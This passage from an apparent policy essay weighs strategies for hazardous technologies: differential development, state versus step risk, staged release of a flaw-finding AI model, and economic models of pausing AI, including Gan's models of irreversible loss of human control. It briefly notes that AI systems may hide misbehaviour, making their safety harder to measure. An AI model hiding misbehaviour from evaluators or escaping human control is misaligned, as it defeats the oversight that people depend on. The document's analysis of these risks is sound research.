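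Ignorance is not neutral either. The judges who never heard the recording reached their verdicts with less information, and their standard was no purer. Someone who has never met an argument against a custom is as much a product of what he happened to read as someone who has. Comparing unexposed people with exposed ones is useful for seeing what exposure changed, but it does not show that the unexposed people's views are correct.

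### Remedies

The surest remedy is to keep the information from the people who must decide. Wistrich and colleagues propose that courts assign two judges to each case, one to handle settlement talks and disputes over evidence and the other to decide the outcome. The judges could swap roles in the next case. The main drawback is that both have to learn the facts. The arrangement works because somebody can recognise in advance what the second judge should not see. With a new idea, the people who choose what to withhold must already have met the idea, and its effects on them may influence their choice.

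Judges do not reliably know when they need such protection. Wistrich and colleagues cite a 1943 Connecticut court opinion stating that a judge lacks enough control over his mind to know whether inadmissible evidence will affect his decision. Still, some of the judges they tested wrote that they would withdraw from the case involving the privileged recording, including one who added a box for that answer.

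Better jury instructions would require fewer resources. Steblay and colleagues found that jurors may comply more when the judge explains why evidence is inadmissible, though individual studies disagree. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (2025) found "early promise" in new methods based on psychological theories. Instructions can also backfire. In Steblay's meta-analysis, contested evidence that the judge admitted had an especially strong effect, so publicly arguing over whether people should hear an idea may give it more weight.

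Another possibility is to expose a small group to the idea first, while others wait to see what happens to them. The wait should be long, because shifts in opinion can fade. A survey taken just after the AI conversations would have shown a shift of 12.9 points, and one taken months later would have shown less than two. For the same reason, a delay between a persuasive campaign and an irreversible vote would remove much of the campaign's influence. But delay doesn't help if the change lasts, and a group whose values have changed might warmly recommend the idea to everyone else.

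Organisers of a deliberation could also give different groups the same arguments in different orders. If all the groups reach similar conclusions, order probably matters little. If they don't, the organisers have reason to distrust any single group's conclusion, though they still have to find out why the groups differ. Small panels would miss most such problems. The test about the police search, with 93 judges in two groups, would have missed a 10-percentage-point difference about four times out of five.

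Keeping some groups unexposed to an idea provides a comparison that no other method can, but it is also the hardest method to justify and maintain. The unexposed people cannot give informed consent without learning roughly what they are missing, which is Szilard's dilemma again. If the idea matters, they will hear about it from their neighbours, and whoever controls what they read could easily abuse that power. Temporarily separating a few volunteer panels seems defensible, but keeping a whole population ignorant for the sake of a comparison does not.

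People facing a hard question could write down beforehand what they believe, how confident they are, what they value and what evidence would change their minds. This takes very little effort, and researchers in the persuasion experiments could measure a change because they asked people for their opinions before the conversation. If people later change their minds without having seen the evidence they listed, they have a reason to stop and check. They can't tell from the record whether the earlier or later view was better, and someone who has made a view public may defend it out of pride. The record has to be made before people encounter the new idea, so groups that expect to meet powerful new arguments, from AI systems or anyone else, would have to start early.

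## Making protective discoveries first

Researchers and governments can develop protection against a dangerous technology before the danger arrives. Bostrom named this strategy differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper about threats to humanity's whole future. He defined it as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", and he particularly wanted to speed up technologies that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Later writers often shorten the name to differential technology development.

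Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needs no rare materials or large factories. Imperfect regulation may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal for a machine that can copy itself in the wild. People have more influence over how fast each technology develops, and perhaps over which one comes first. For biotechnology, Bostrom proposed promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

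In his later statement of the principle, he writes of slowing the "development" of dangerous technologies rather than their "implementation". This change matters for hazardous knowledge because restricting only the use of a discovery still lets people make and spread it.

### Why order matters even if everything gets invented

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture doesn't undermine the principle, because it doesn't specify when each capability will arrive. A vaccine is far more useful a year before a man-made disease appears than a year after. If protection can't come first, shortening the gap still improves the chance that other countermeasures, or luck, will keep people safe until it arrives. Bostrom adds that societies may be getting better at handling dangerous inventions, which would be a reason to delay the worst ones.

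The dates of inventions also seem to depend a good deal on chance. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives the example of Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator. Babbage designed it in the 1820s, but engineers didn't finish building most of it until 1991, although those of his own day could probably have made the parts precisely enough.

Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. He thinks developing vaccines first would have prevented the great epidemics in the Americas, but this assumes that Europeans would have vaccinated the people they were conquering. He also imagines a world that developed space rockets before nuclear weapons and had settlements on other planets by the time it could destroy itself. That world would also have had missiles ready to carry its first warheads, so it is hard to say whether it would have been safer.

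Differential development makes no sense in Bostrom's original urn, where the colour of each ball is a complete surprise, so he amends the metaphor. Some balls now have a texture that hints at their colour, and some are connected by strings, so that pulling out one drags others along. The urn is also shaped like a tube, because some technologies have to come before others.

Suppose again that 1 ball in 1,000 is black, and that 90 per cent of black balls and 5 per cent of the others feel rough. If everybody left the rough balls alone, each discovery would have about 1 chance in 9,500 of being black, and the risk of drawing at least one black ball in 1,000 discoveries would fall from 63 per cent to 10 per cent. People would also give up one harmless discovery in twenty.

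But Bostrom also imagines many people drawing from the urn instead of one, in pursuit of "gold and glory, and citations". If one draw in ten came from people who ignored the balls' texture, the risk would be 18 per cent. People who wanted weapons would deliberately pick rough balls, nearly 2 per cent of which would be black.

The amended urn model is based on the assumption that people can often recognise danger in advance, and it includes the possibility that work on a protection may also help produce a weapon. Bostrom admits that making protective discoveries first does not solve a lasting weakness, where protection is much harder to develop than the weapon or where attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances. In those cases, it only gives people more time.

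### Safety devices, defences and substitutes

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, extended the idea from pairs of technologies to whole portfolios. They propose that funders and regulators look for chances to delay technologies that increase a particular risk and to advance those that reduce it. They model this on the promotion of low-emission energy to limit climate change.

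Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper, distinguishes three kinds of helpful technology. Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture does to a power station. Defensive technologies protect people without changing the basic technology. Sandberg's examples are seat belts and airbags in cars. Substitutes do the same job with less risk, like the replacements for ozone-destroying chemicals.

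Timing matters within a single project too. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without a code from using the weapon. The armed forces resented them and took many years to install them properly, and Sandberg notes that officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. He concludes that safety devices often achieve little if engineers add them after people are used to working without them.

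Solar power is the best evidence that governments and firms can speed up a substitute. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings would cut it to about 11 per cent of its starting level. People who bought expensive early panels helped make panels cheap for everyone else. Sandberg thinks this is a better model than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, which each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race. Extra money also goes further in neglected fields, because researchers often learn the most from the first studies of a subject.

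Delaying a technology is harder. Sandberg concludes from past bans that they can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes and enforces the decision. American export controls on strong encryption largely failed in the 1990s because anyone could copy a program and carry it abroad. A 2006 American law on online gambling did better by stopping banks and card companies from paying the gambling sites. People could still get around the law, but no large American market developed.

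None of the bans Sandberg examined was completely effective, and some restrained the wrong people. Researchers in universities and firms usually obey the law, while criminals and hobbyists often do not. Prohibiting recreational drugs drastically cut scientific research on them while illegal producers kept innovating, which is nearly the opposite of what differential development recommends.

The claims for the approach have become more modest. An earlier version of the paper, also called *Differential technology development* (2022), presented it as a principle of responsible innovation and concluded that it could still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. The December 2023 revision describes it as one lens for generating policy options, which people should then judge more broadly. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), drops the old name. According to all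 three versions, people can "sometimes" foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. That justifies looking for opportunities, though people can't rely on finding one for every danger.

### Risk that builds up and risk taken in one step

Whether to hurry or wait depends on whether people face a state risk or a step risk, a distinction that EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a particular situation and accumulates with time, like the risk of an asteroid impact. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation and generally does not depend on how long the move takes. The arrival of very powerful AI may be the clearest example of a step risk.

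Suppose the world faces a state risk of catastrophe of 0.2 per cent a year, and a new technology would end this risk. Introducing the technology today carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and every ten years of preparation halves the risk of introducing it.

| Wait before the step | Risk during the wait | Risk at the step | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 years | 2.0% | 5.0% | 6.9% |
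| 20 years | 3.9% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 9.5% | 0.3% | 9.8% |
| 100 years | 18.1% | 0.01% | 18.2% |

The totals can be slightly less than the sums of the two risks because the step matters only if people survive the wait. Waiting reduces the step risk but increases the state risk, and the best wait is about 18 years. If the state risk were 1 per cent a year, it would be best not to wait. The same is true if preparation achieves nothing, because then waiting only adds risk.

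The EA Forum entry associates state risks mainly with nature and step risks with human inventions. This is only a rough guide, since nuclear weapons are a human invention but create a risk of war for as long as they exist.

In 2002 Bostrom used similar reasoning to argue for developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before advanced nanotechnology. He thought a superintelligence could help people build defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Suppose superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk whenever it arrives, and nanotechnology carries a 5 per cent risk if people face it alone but 1 per cent if they have a superintelligence to help. The total risk is 10.9 per cent with superintelligence first and 14.5 per cent with nanotechnology first.

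But reaching superintelligence sooner leaves less time to make it safe. If the rush raises its risk above about 13.6 per cent, developing it first no longer has an advantage. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) calls this the main problem with the strategy and recommends slowing other dangerous technologies instead, which would not reduce the time for AI safety work.

Bostrom's own advice also changed. In 2002 he saw a strong initial case for pursuing information technology as vigorously as possible. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on his 2014 book, he came to see fast progress in computer hardware as broadly undesirable, because he judged the state risk before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. Kenzi Amodei, who discussed the chapter with the group's organiser, objected on the basis of the "Great Filter", the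 idea that something prevents most life from ever spreading to the stars. If it usually stops civilizations at about our stage, the state risk may be higher than it looks. Applying the principle requires estimating both risks, and the estimates for AI are little more than guesses.

### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, built a political programme around a similar idea in a November 2023 essay. He called it d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic, and offered it as an alternative to speeding up all technology. He wants to favour tools that let people protect themselves, such as air filters against airborne disease and software that is hard to break into. Bostrom's most general protection against black balls would require worldwide surveillance, but Buterin distrusts any protection that depends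 on a powerful authority and looks for defences that work without one.

The programme's weakness is that it is slow. Replacing the ventilation in a country's buildings takes decades, and Buterin acknowledged in a January 2025 follow-up that very powerful AI might arrive much sooner. He proposed making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for the harm it does. In case liability proved insufficient, he also suggested building controls into large-scale computing hardware that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. This would give defensive work more time but sacrifice some decentralisation, because somebody has to operate the controls.

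### Giving defenders the same tool first

When attackers and defenders use the same tool, it is impossible to develop the defensive one first. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, give the example of AI systems that find software flaws. They argue that what matters in such cases is whether defenders can use the tool before harmful uses spread. An AI company can influence this by staging the release, as Anthropic did when it initially offered Claude Mythos only to selected partners.

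The value of the head start depends on how fast people install fixes. Suppose defenders find and fix a flaw on the first day, and half of the machines still exposed receive the fix each month. After three months 12.5 per cent remain exposed, and after six months 1.6 per cent. If a fifth of all machines never receive updates, 21 per cent are still exposed after six months, and at least 20 per cent will stay exposed however long the head start.

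Evidence from 2026 suggests that such a head start is real but short, because open-weight models soon catch up at finding flaws. Defenders seem to have used the time, given the record number of serious vulnerabilities reported in June. But that count does not show how many users installed the fixes, or how many of the flaws were found because of early access to Mythos.

Staged release also disadvantages everyone outside the selected group. Partners will first examine the software they make or depend on, so the maintainers of a small but widely used program may get less help than a large company. Because a published fix also helps attackers, partners need to reach outsiders before publishing, which makes the secret harder to keep.

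In 2002 Bostrom wrote that developments which help attack and defence equally are neutral for security unless "countries we identify as responsible" make them first. A foreign government that is not on the list of partners may also see the arrangement differently, conclude that its rivals have gained a weapon, and hurry to build its own system.

### Poor foresight and tools that serve both sides

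Inventors are often bad judges of their own inventions. When asked whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Hiram Maxim answered, "No, it will make war impossible." Experts whose job is to spot danger also miss it. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that did not reflect radar. Soviet officials told him the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber.

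A deeper difficulty is that few people know enough to care about a technology while it is new and easy to influence, and by the time more people do, it is hard to change. Sandberg attributes this point to the scholar David Collingridge.

Sandberg replies that foresight is unreliable but not hopeless. People can predict a danger fairly well when it follows from the feature that defines the technology. Physicists knew long before 1945 that a nuclear weapon would be far more destructive than any other, because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. He adds that people who disagree about whether a technology is good can often agree on what would make it safer.

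The threat from quantum computers meets these conditions unusually well. A fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption in use today. Cryptographers have known this for years, so they are preparing codes that it could not break. Even here the defence must come early, because an enemy can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them once such a computer exists. If a government needs its messages to stay secret for ten years and takes eight years to change its systems, it must start 18 years before the first one is built.

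Many tools can be used for both protection and harm, whatever anyone predicts. Sometimes researchers must study a danger to develop protection against it, so delaying the dangerous work also delays the protection. Protections can also create new dangers. Biologists have proposed giving engineered organisms a different genetic code so that their genes cannot pass into wild species, but Sandberg warns that designers would have to make sure such organisms did not gain an advantage over natural ones. He prefers protections that are simple, act directly on the danger and can themselves be made safe.

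Protection can even make an attack more attractive. A government that could shield its cities from nuclear missiles would have less to fear from striking first, and one that had vaccinated its soldiers could use a disease as a weapon with less risk to them. This objection is strongest when one side keeps the protection to itself. It is weaker for defences that spread easily to everyone, which is one of the qualities Sandberg says to look for. Chan and colleagues note a related dispute about whether the spread of nuclear weapons has made peace more secure through deterrence. If it has, an advantage for attackers need not end in disaster, but deterrence does not work on people who are willing to die.

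Protective work also needs funding. A firm can sell a new drug more easily than a detector for a disease that does not exist yet, and Nielsen (2024) treats the problem as one of aligning markets and other institutions with differential development. Sandberg thinks it helps that funders rarely have to agree. The unilateralist's curse works in reverse for a useful project. If ten funders each have only a 20 per cent chance of seeing its value, the chance that at least one will support it is 89 per cent. The curse still applies if a funder mistakes a dangerous project for a protective one. New money for protective work also meets less resistance than cuts to dangerous work, as long as other researchers do not think the money is coming out of their own budgets.

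### What AI could do for protection

AI could help most where protection is short of skilled labour. Sandberg observes that the most promising protective work is often unglamorous. Automated research systems could do it without the incentive of prestige. They could search for flaws in neglected software, look for early signs of an outbreak, design vaccines against whole families of viruses, or improve the checks that companies make before selling synthetic DNA. Trials, manufacturing and installation would remain slow, so faster research could put an attack ahead of its defence. Governments that expect AI to shorten design could therefore prepare trial sites and factories in advance.

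Chan and colleagues suggest that AI systems that forecast well might help governments predict when and how an attacker would use a weapon of mass destruction. If companies can automate forecasting more easily than the skills behind such weapons, faster AI research would strengthen the defence at every level of danger. Nobody yet knows which is easier to automate. Better forecasts might also give officials time to adapt their rules, although they would not make institutions act faster.

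Work on making AI itself safe may gain less from automation. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can measure an AI system's abilities more easily than its safety, especially if the system tries to hide its misbehaviour, so automation may speed up research on abilities more. They recommend that companies measure this difference, for example by testing AI systems on both kinds of research and asking staff on safety and other teams how much time AI saves them. A company that found its safety teams falling behind could give them more computing power or slow the other work.

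## When waiting is worth its cost

A company that slows its work on AI abilities gives its safety teams time to catch up, but it also delays any benefits of that work. The delay can be worthwhile if people use it to learn something they would otherwise have learned too late to change course. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that planners who ignore this chance to learn will make irreversible choices too readily. The value of keeping a choice open until people know more is called option value.

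### A wait of one period

Suppose a new technology has a 90 per cent chance of being benign, in which case it yields a benefit of 100 in each of two periods. Otherwise it does permanent damage of 1,000. Developing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 80. Never developing it has a value of zero, so a planner who compared only those two choices would go ahead.

But if one period of waiting reveals whether the technology is harmful, people can wait, develop it only if it is benign, and collect 100 once. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 = 90. It gives up an expected benefit of 90 in the first period and avoids an expected loss of 100, for a net gain of 10. The net gain would be the same if the technology lasted for fifty periods, because waiting would still give up only one period of benefits.

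All of this gain comes from learning. If waiting revealed nothing, developing the technology a period late would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, and dropping it would be better. Even if a test never flags a benign technology as harmful, waiting for its result beats immediate development only if the test catches more than 90 per cent of harmful technologies.

Enforcing a wait also takes resources, and a rival may develop the technology in the meantime. Suppose enforcement reduces the value of waiting by 5, and a rival goes ahead with probability q, in which case everyone gets the 80 that immediate development is worth. Waiting is then worth (1 − q) × 90 + q × 80 − 5, or 85 − 10q, which is more than 80 only if q is below one half. When many groups are about to make a discovery, q is close to one, and a lone group gains nothing by waiting.

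Two rivals with these payoffs would each prefer that both wait, because each would then get 85. Yet either will go ahead if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. An agreement between them needs only to assure each that the other will wait. But if the first to develop the technology also wins a prize worth more than 5, each rival gains by breaking the agreement even when it is sure the other will keep it.

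The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how fast a society should adopt a transformative technology while still learning about its harms. According to *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), they show that delaying adoption can be best if the harms are partly irreversible. Slow adoption helps less with hazardous knowledge, which can spread before anyone uses it.

### What a lost year of research costs

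People who oppose delay often point to the deaths that research would have prevented. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, estimates what the world would lose by stopping all science for one year. Average life expectancy had been rising by about 0.34 years a year, and he credits science with 56 per cent of that, so each person would lose about ten weeks of life. He also assumes that the pause would lower incomes by 0.25 per cent in every later year.

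Clancy weighs these losses against the danger that science will let small groups engineer deadly viruses. In his simplest calculation, a parent knows that this dangerous period will begin when their child is born, and that pausing science would delay it by a year. Without the pause, the child spends one more year at an annual risk d of being killed. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss from continuing science is 2d lifetimes. The benefits of science arrive slowly, so only the grandchild enjoys them, through a lifetime made 0.125 per cent better by income and 0.261 per cent better by health. The expected loss equals these benefits when 2d is 0.386 per cent, so the break-even annual risk is about 0.19 per cent. Clancy's preferred full model puts it at 0.12 per cent.

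He compares this with forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people debated threats to humanity. Half were superforecasters, who had done well at predicting near-term events, and half were experts on the threats. Clancy infers from their answers that the added annual risk of death would be between 0.002 and 0.04 per cent. The top of that range is a third of his break-even figure, so on these numbers science should continue.

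The possibility of extinction makes it much less clear whether faster science is desirable. The experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, someone who accepts the experts' figures should not want faster science if they value humanity's future at more than 100 years of present welfare, while someone who accepts the superforecasters' figures would have to value the future enormously to agree. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but all the forecasts predate the AI systems of 2026, and only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity.

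Jones asks a similar question about AI, using a model in which it makes incomes grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a yearly chance of killing everyone. Continuing to use AI is worthwhile as long as the growth rate exceeds the yearly risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. That value is about six for an average American. A 1 per cent yearly risk is therefore an expected loss of 6 per cent, which is less than the 10 per cent growth, so AI is worth using. At a 2 per cent risk, the expected loss rises to 12 per cent and people should stop using AI at once.

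A year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so in the 1 per cent case they should stop when a year is worth ten years' consumption. When that happens depends on how quickly extra money stops improving people's lives, which economists measure by a coefficient of risk aversion.

| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Income at the end | Chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
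| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly reports that a planner with risk aversion above 1 should tolerate very little risk of extinction, however fast AI makes the economy grow. Jones says that his risk figures are "completely made up", so the table shows only how the answer depends on the assumptions.

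Medicine is the exception to this caution. A fourth car adds little to a rich person's life, but an extra year of healthy life does not lose its value in the same way. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy, that if AI halved mortality, the extinction risk worth accepting would rise from 4 per cent to "25 percent or even more". These medical benefits are the most serious argument against delay, because people who are old or ill now cannot wait for them.

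If a one-year pause in all science shortened everyone's life by ten weeks, the average person with 40 years left would lose roughly 0.5 per cent of their remaining life. The pause would then have to lower the risk of everyone dying today by about half a percentage point to save as much life as it lost. Counting future generations would lower this threshold, and counting lost income would raise it.

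Jones's simple model cannot show the benefit of waiting for information, because nobody in it learns how dangerous AI is. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extended his work to pauses. In August 2025 its author reported an error in the code behind the pause results. With the code corrected, a pause was best in some cases.

### Whether faster growth can be safer

Waiting also leaves existing dangers in place. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster progress can therefore lower the total risk of an existential catastrophe. They distinguish state risk from step risk, which they call transition risk. Suppose people must pass through a stage of technology that carries a state risk of 0.5 per cent a year. The total risk is 22 per cent if this takes 50 years and 12 per cent if it takes 25.

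Their second reason is that richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. Risk may therefore rise as technology advances and then fall as people get richer, and faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner. In an earlier version of the paper, Aschenbrenner warned that even brief stagnation could greatly reduce humanity's prospects. But he also found that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and safety research yields less and less.

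Step risk complicates the argument. According to a paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), running the same experiments sooner doesn't change their total risk. But if doubling the pace of experiments more than doubles the danger per year, going faster raises that total. The safest rate of growth is then above zero as long as there is any state risk.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Adding it up over a period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). Suppose that crossing a dangerous stage at today's pace adds 0.10 to H from existing dangers and 0.05 from new steps. At s times today's pace, the stage takes 1/s as long, so existing dangers add 0.10/s. If the yearly hazard of new steps rises with the square of the pace, they add 0.05 × s.

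| Pace | From existing dangers | From new steps | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of today's | 1.00 | 0.005 | 63% |
| Half of today's | 0.20 | 0.025 | 20% |
| Today's | 0.10 | 0.05 | 14% |
| 1.4 times today's | 0.07 | 0.07 | 13% |
| Twice today's | 0.05 | 0.10 | 14% |
| Ten times today's | 0.01 | 0.50 | 40% |

The safest pace here is about 1.4 times today's. It would be a little under half of today's if existing dangers were ten times smaller, and about 4.5 times today's if new steps were ten times less dangerous. Nobody has measured the size of existing dangers or the danger of new steps for the world as a whole. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high", which is a weaker claim than saying that any acceleration is safer.

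The argument against permanent stagnation is stronger. A society that stopped inventing would avoid all further step risk, but if it still faced a state risk of 0.2 per cent a year, its chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years would be 86 per cent. This is not an argument against a pause of a year or two, unless the pause is likely to become permanent.

Aschenbrenner made the case for growth to general readers in *The Risks of Stagnation*. In *AI acceleration*, the newsletter Faster, Please! uses the joint paper to suggest that faster AI progress may be safer. It also reports Aschenbrenner's fear that China might develop superintelligence first and impose lasting authoritarian control. For people who share that fear, the main drawback of delay is that a rival might develop superintelligence first.

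Critics doubt that growth leads reliably to safety. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that if risk is low now and growth would raise it sharply before bringing safety, stagnation might be better. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of the earlier version, another commenter points out that countries may pay for dangerous weapons out of fear of conquest, however rich they become. The Cold War supports this objection, because the superpowers built up their nuclear arsenals while growing richer.

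Trammell and Aschenbrenner's claim also concerns "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up every kind of technology equally, and AI seems unlikely to do that. They accept that acceleration can raise risk when policy fails badly enough or when acceleration is itself a source of danger.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that pausing AI alone tends to lower total existential risk if the danger from AI is large relative to all other existential risks combined, and to raise it if that danger is relatively small.

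### Models of pacing AI

Two papers from November 2026 examine how fast AI companies should go. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models one company that divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. The model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. Gan writes the hazard at each moment as

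(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard of having a model of a given ability in the world, k is the step hazard of each advance, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slowing down adds months of state hazard, so it lowers risk only if safety research adds enough to S in the extra time.

Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Strict limits on risk, enforced by outside assessors, would cut that to 40 per cent. Gan treats these limits as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, to achieve this reduction, each month of safety research must remove 8.3 per cent of all later danger. Gan therefore assumes the benefit of the pause and derives the productivity of safety research from it.

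The benefit depends heavily on that productivity. If the full-speed risk stays at 75 per cent, Gan's formula for the pause gives a remaining risk of 17 per cent if safety research is twice as productive, 57 per cent if it is half as productive, and 76 per cent if it achieves nothing. In the last case the pause slightly raises the risk, because the first model remains dangerous and the research does nothing to reduce that danger.

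Gan then asks whether a regulator could keep the hazard below about 5 per cent a month while delaying every advance by at most a year, so that a rival does not catch up. Without safety knowledge, the last model's hazard would be 57 times the limit. Reducing it to the limit would take at least 17.2 months, even if the company used all its computing power for safety research. The company has 30 months, so no policy can meet both conditions if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed.

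At 0.69 times the assumed productivity, one policy keeps both. The company spends a year only on safety, then follows its original development path. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the path needs an eighth of its computers instead of half, and the company keeps using the rest for safety work. The risk of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent. But customers get nothing for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13 per cent of the value of the company's services.

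In the main scenario, the best time to pause is at the start, when little is dangerous yet and all the danger that new knowledge could reduce still lies ahead. But if stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes useless for later models, the best 12-month pause starts after about nine months. It leaves a risk of 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause. Gan cites a 2026 paper by Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence, which also finds that a later pause can be worth more.

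Pauses can also backfire if unused computers pile up and the company then races ahead. But Gan finds that a year's pause at the start would lower the risk by nearly 5 points even if nobody learned anything, because the company would later spend less time at each dangerous level. This holds only if doubling the speed of progress exactly doubles the monthly hazard. If the hazard more than doubles, catching up could add risk.

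The second paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), adds competition between three companies. A catastrophe at one destroys the prospects of all, but a company that arrives earlier is more likely to win the market. Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must lower the cumulative hazard before a company accepts it. Under a common rule for all three, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough. A racing company requires about 8.3 points, because it counts only a third of the hazard its own speed creates and hopes to take customers from its rivals.

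| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

If only one company slows to the pace of the unlimited common rule, the others slow down somewhat and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk, the common rule still lowers it to 3.8 per cent. By Gan's analysis, the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 will not slow the race, because it commits them to safety audits but does not limit their speed.

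Some of these results follow from the model's assumptions. Gan chose the strength of the competition so that racing companies would put half their computing power into making AI more capable, so the model is not evidence that competition causes such a race. If the period would last less than about 13 months, no strength of competition makes them do this. If safety research achieves nothing, even a common rule would not slow anyone.

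The 69 months are not a recommendation either, because the companies in the model care only about their own prospects, and delay costs them 3 per cent a year. The model leaves out patients who would die waiting for an AI-designed drug and people outside the companies who would suffer in a catastrophe. Gan calls the magnitudes "judgments, not estimates". The conclusion that depends least on these magnitudes is that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every company, since its rivals keep going.

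Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published every capability finding immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Publishing everything would be a poor remedy for hazardous knowledge, because it works by giving that knowledge to everyone.

### Slowing everything or one line of research

The models give little support for slowing all research. Clancy's break-even figures are well above the forecast risks unless extinction is given heavy weight, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing all research can raise total risk. Neither result is an argument against slowing one dangerous line of research while other work continues.

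Clancy's simplest calculation can be adapted to a halt on a single line of research. Suppose that line provides 1 per cent of the benefits of science and all of the danger he considers. Halting it for a year would lose about 17 hours of life per person, compared with ten weeks for halting all science. The break-even risk falls from 0.19 to 0.0019 per cent, just below the bottom of the forecast range, so a halt would be worthwhile on nearly any of the forecasts. If the line provided 10 per cent of the benefits, the break-even risk would be 0.019 per cent, and a halt would be worthwhile only on the higher forecasts.

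This assumes that people can separate the dangerous line of research from the rest. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted it in a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes. He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together "that it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs", and that attempts to keep military science separate from open science last perhaps five years. Clancy replies that even a few years could be valuable if transformative AI is near.

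Gan's models support a selective slowdown more directly, since they examine slowing work on AI abilities while safety research continues. Safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual during the pause if a company gives the computers it frees to safety researchers, but only half as fast if it uses all its computers to serve customers. A regulator would therefore want to check how the company uses its computers, but Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell apart from work that makes AI more capable.

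## Research moratoria and pauses that have been tried

Scientists and governments have tried selective slowdowns several times, halting one dangerous line of research while everything else continued. Biologists called for such halts in 1974, 2012 and 2024, and the American government imposed its own on virus research in 2014 and 2025. The AI companies that paused in 2026 instead held back systems that can work on almost any line of research.

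### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that escaped bacteria might spread cancer, and Berg put the experiment off.

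In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues, several of them leaders in recombinant DNA research, published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment while other work continued. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would copy DNA from animal viruses in bacteria.

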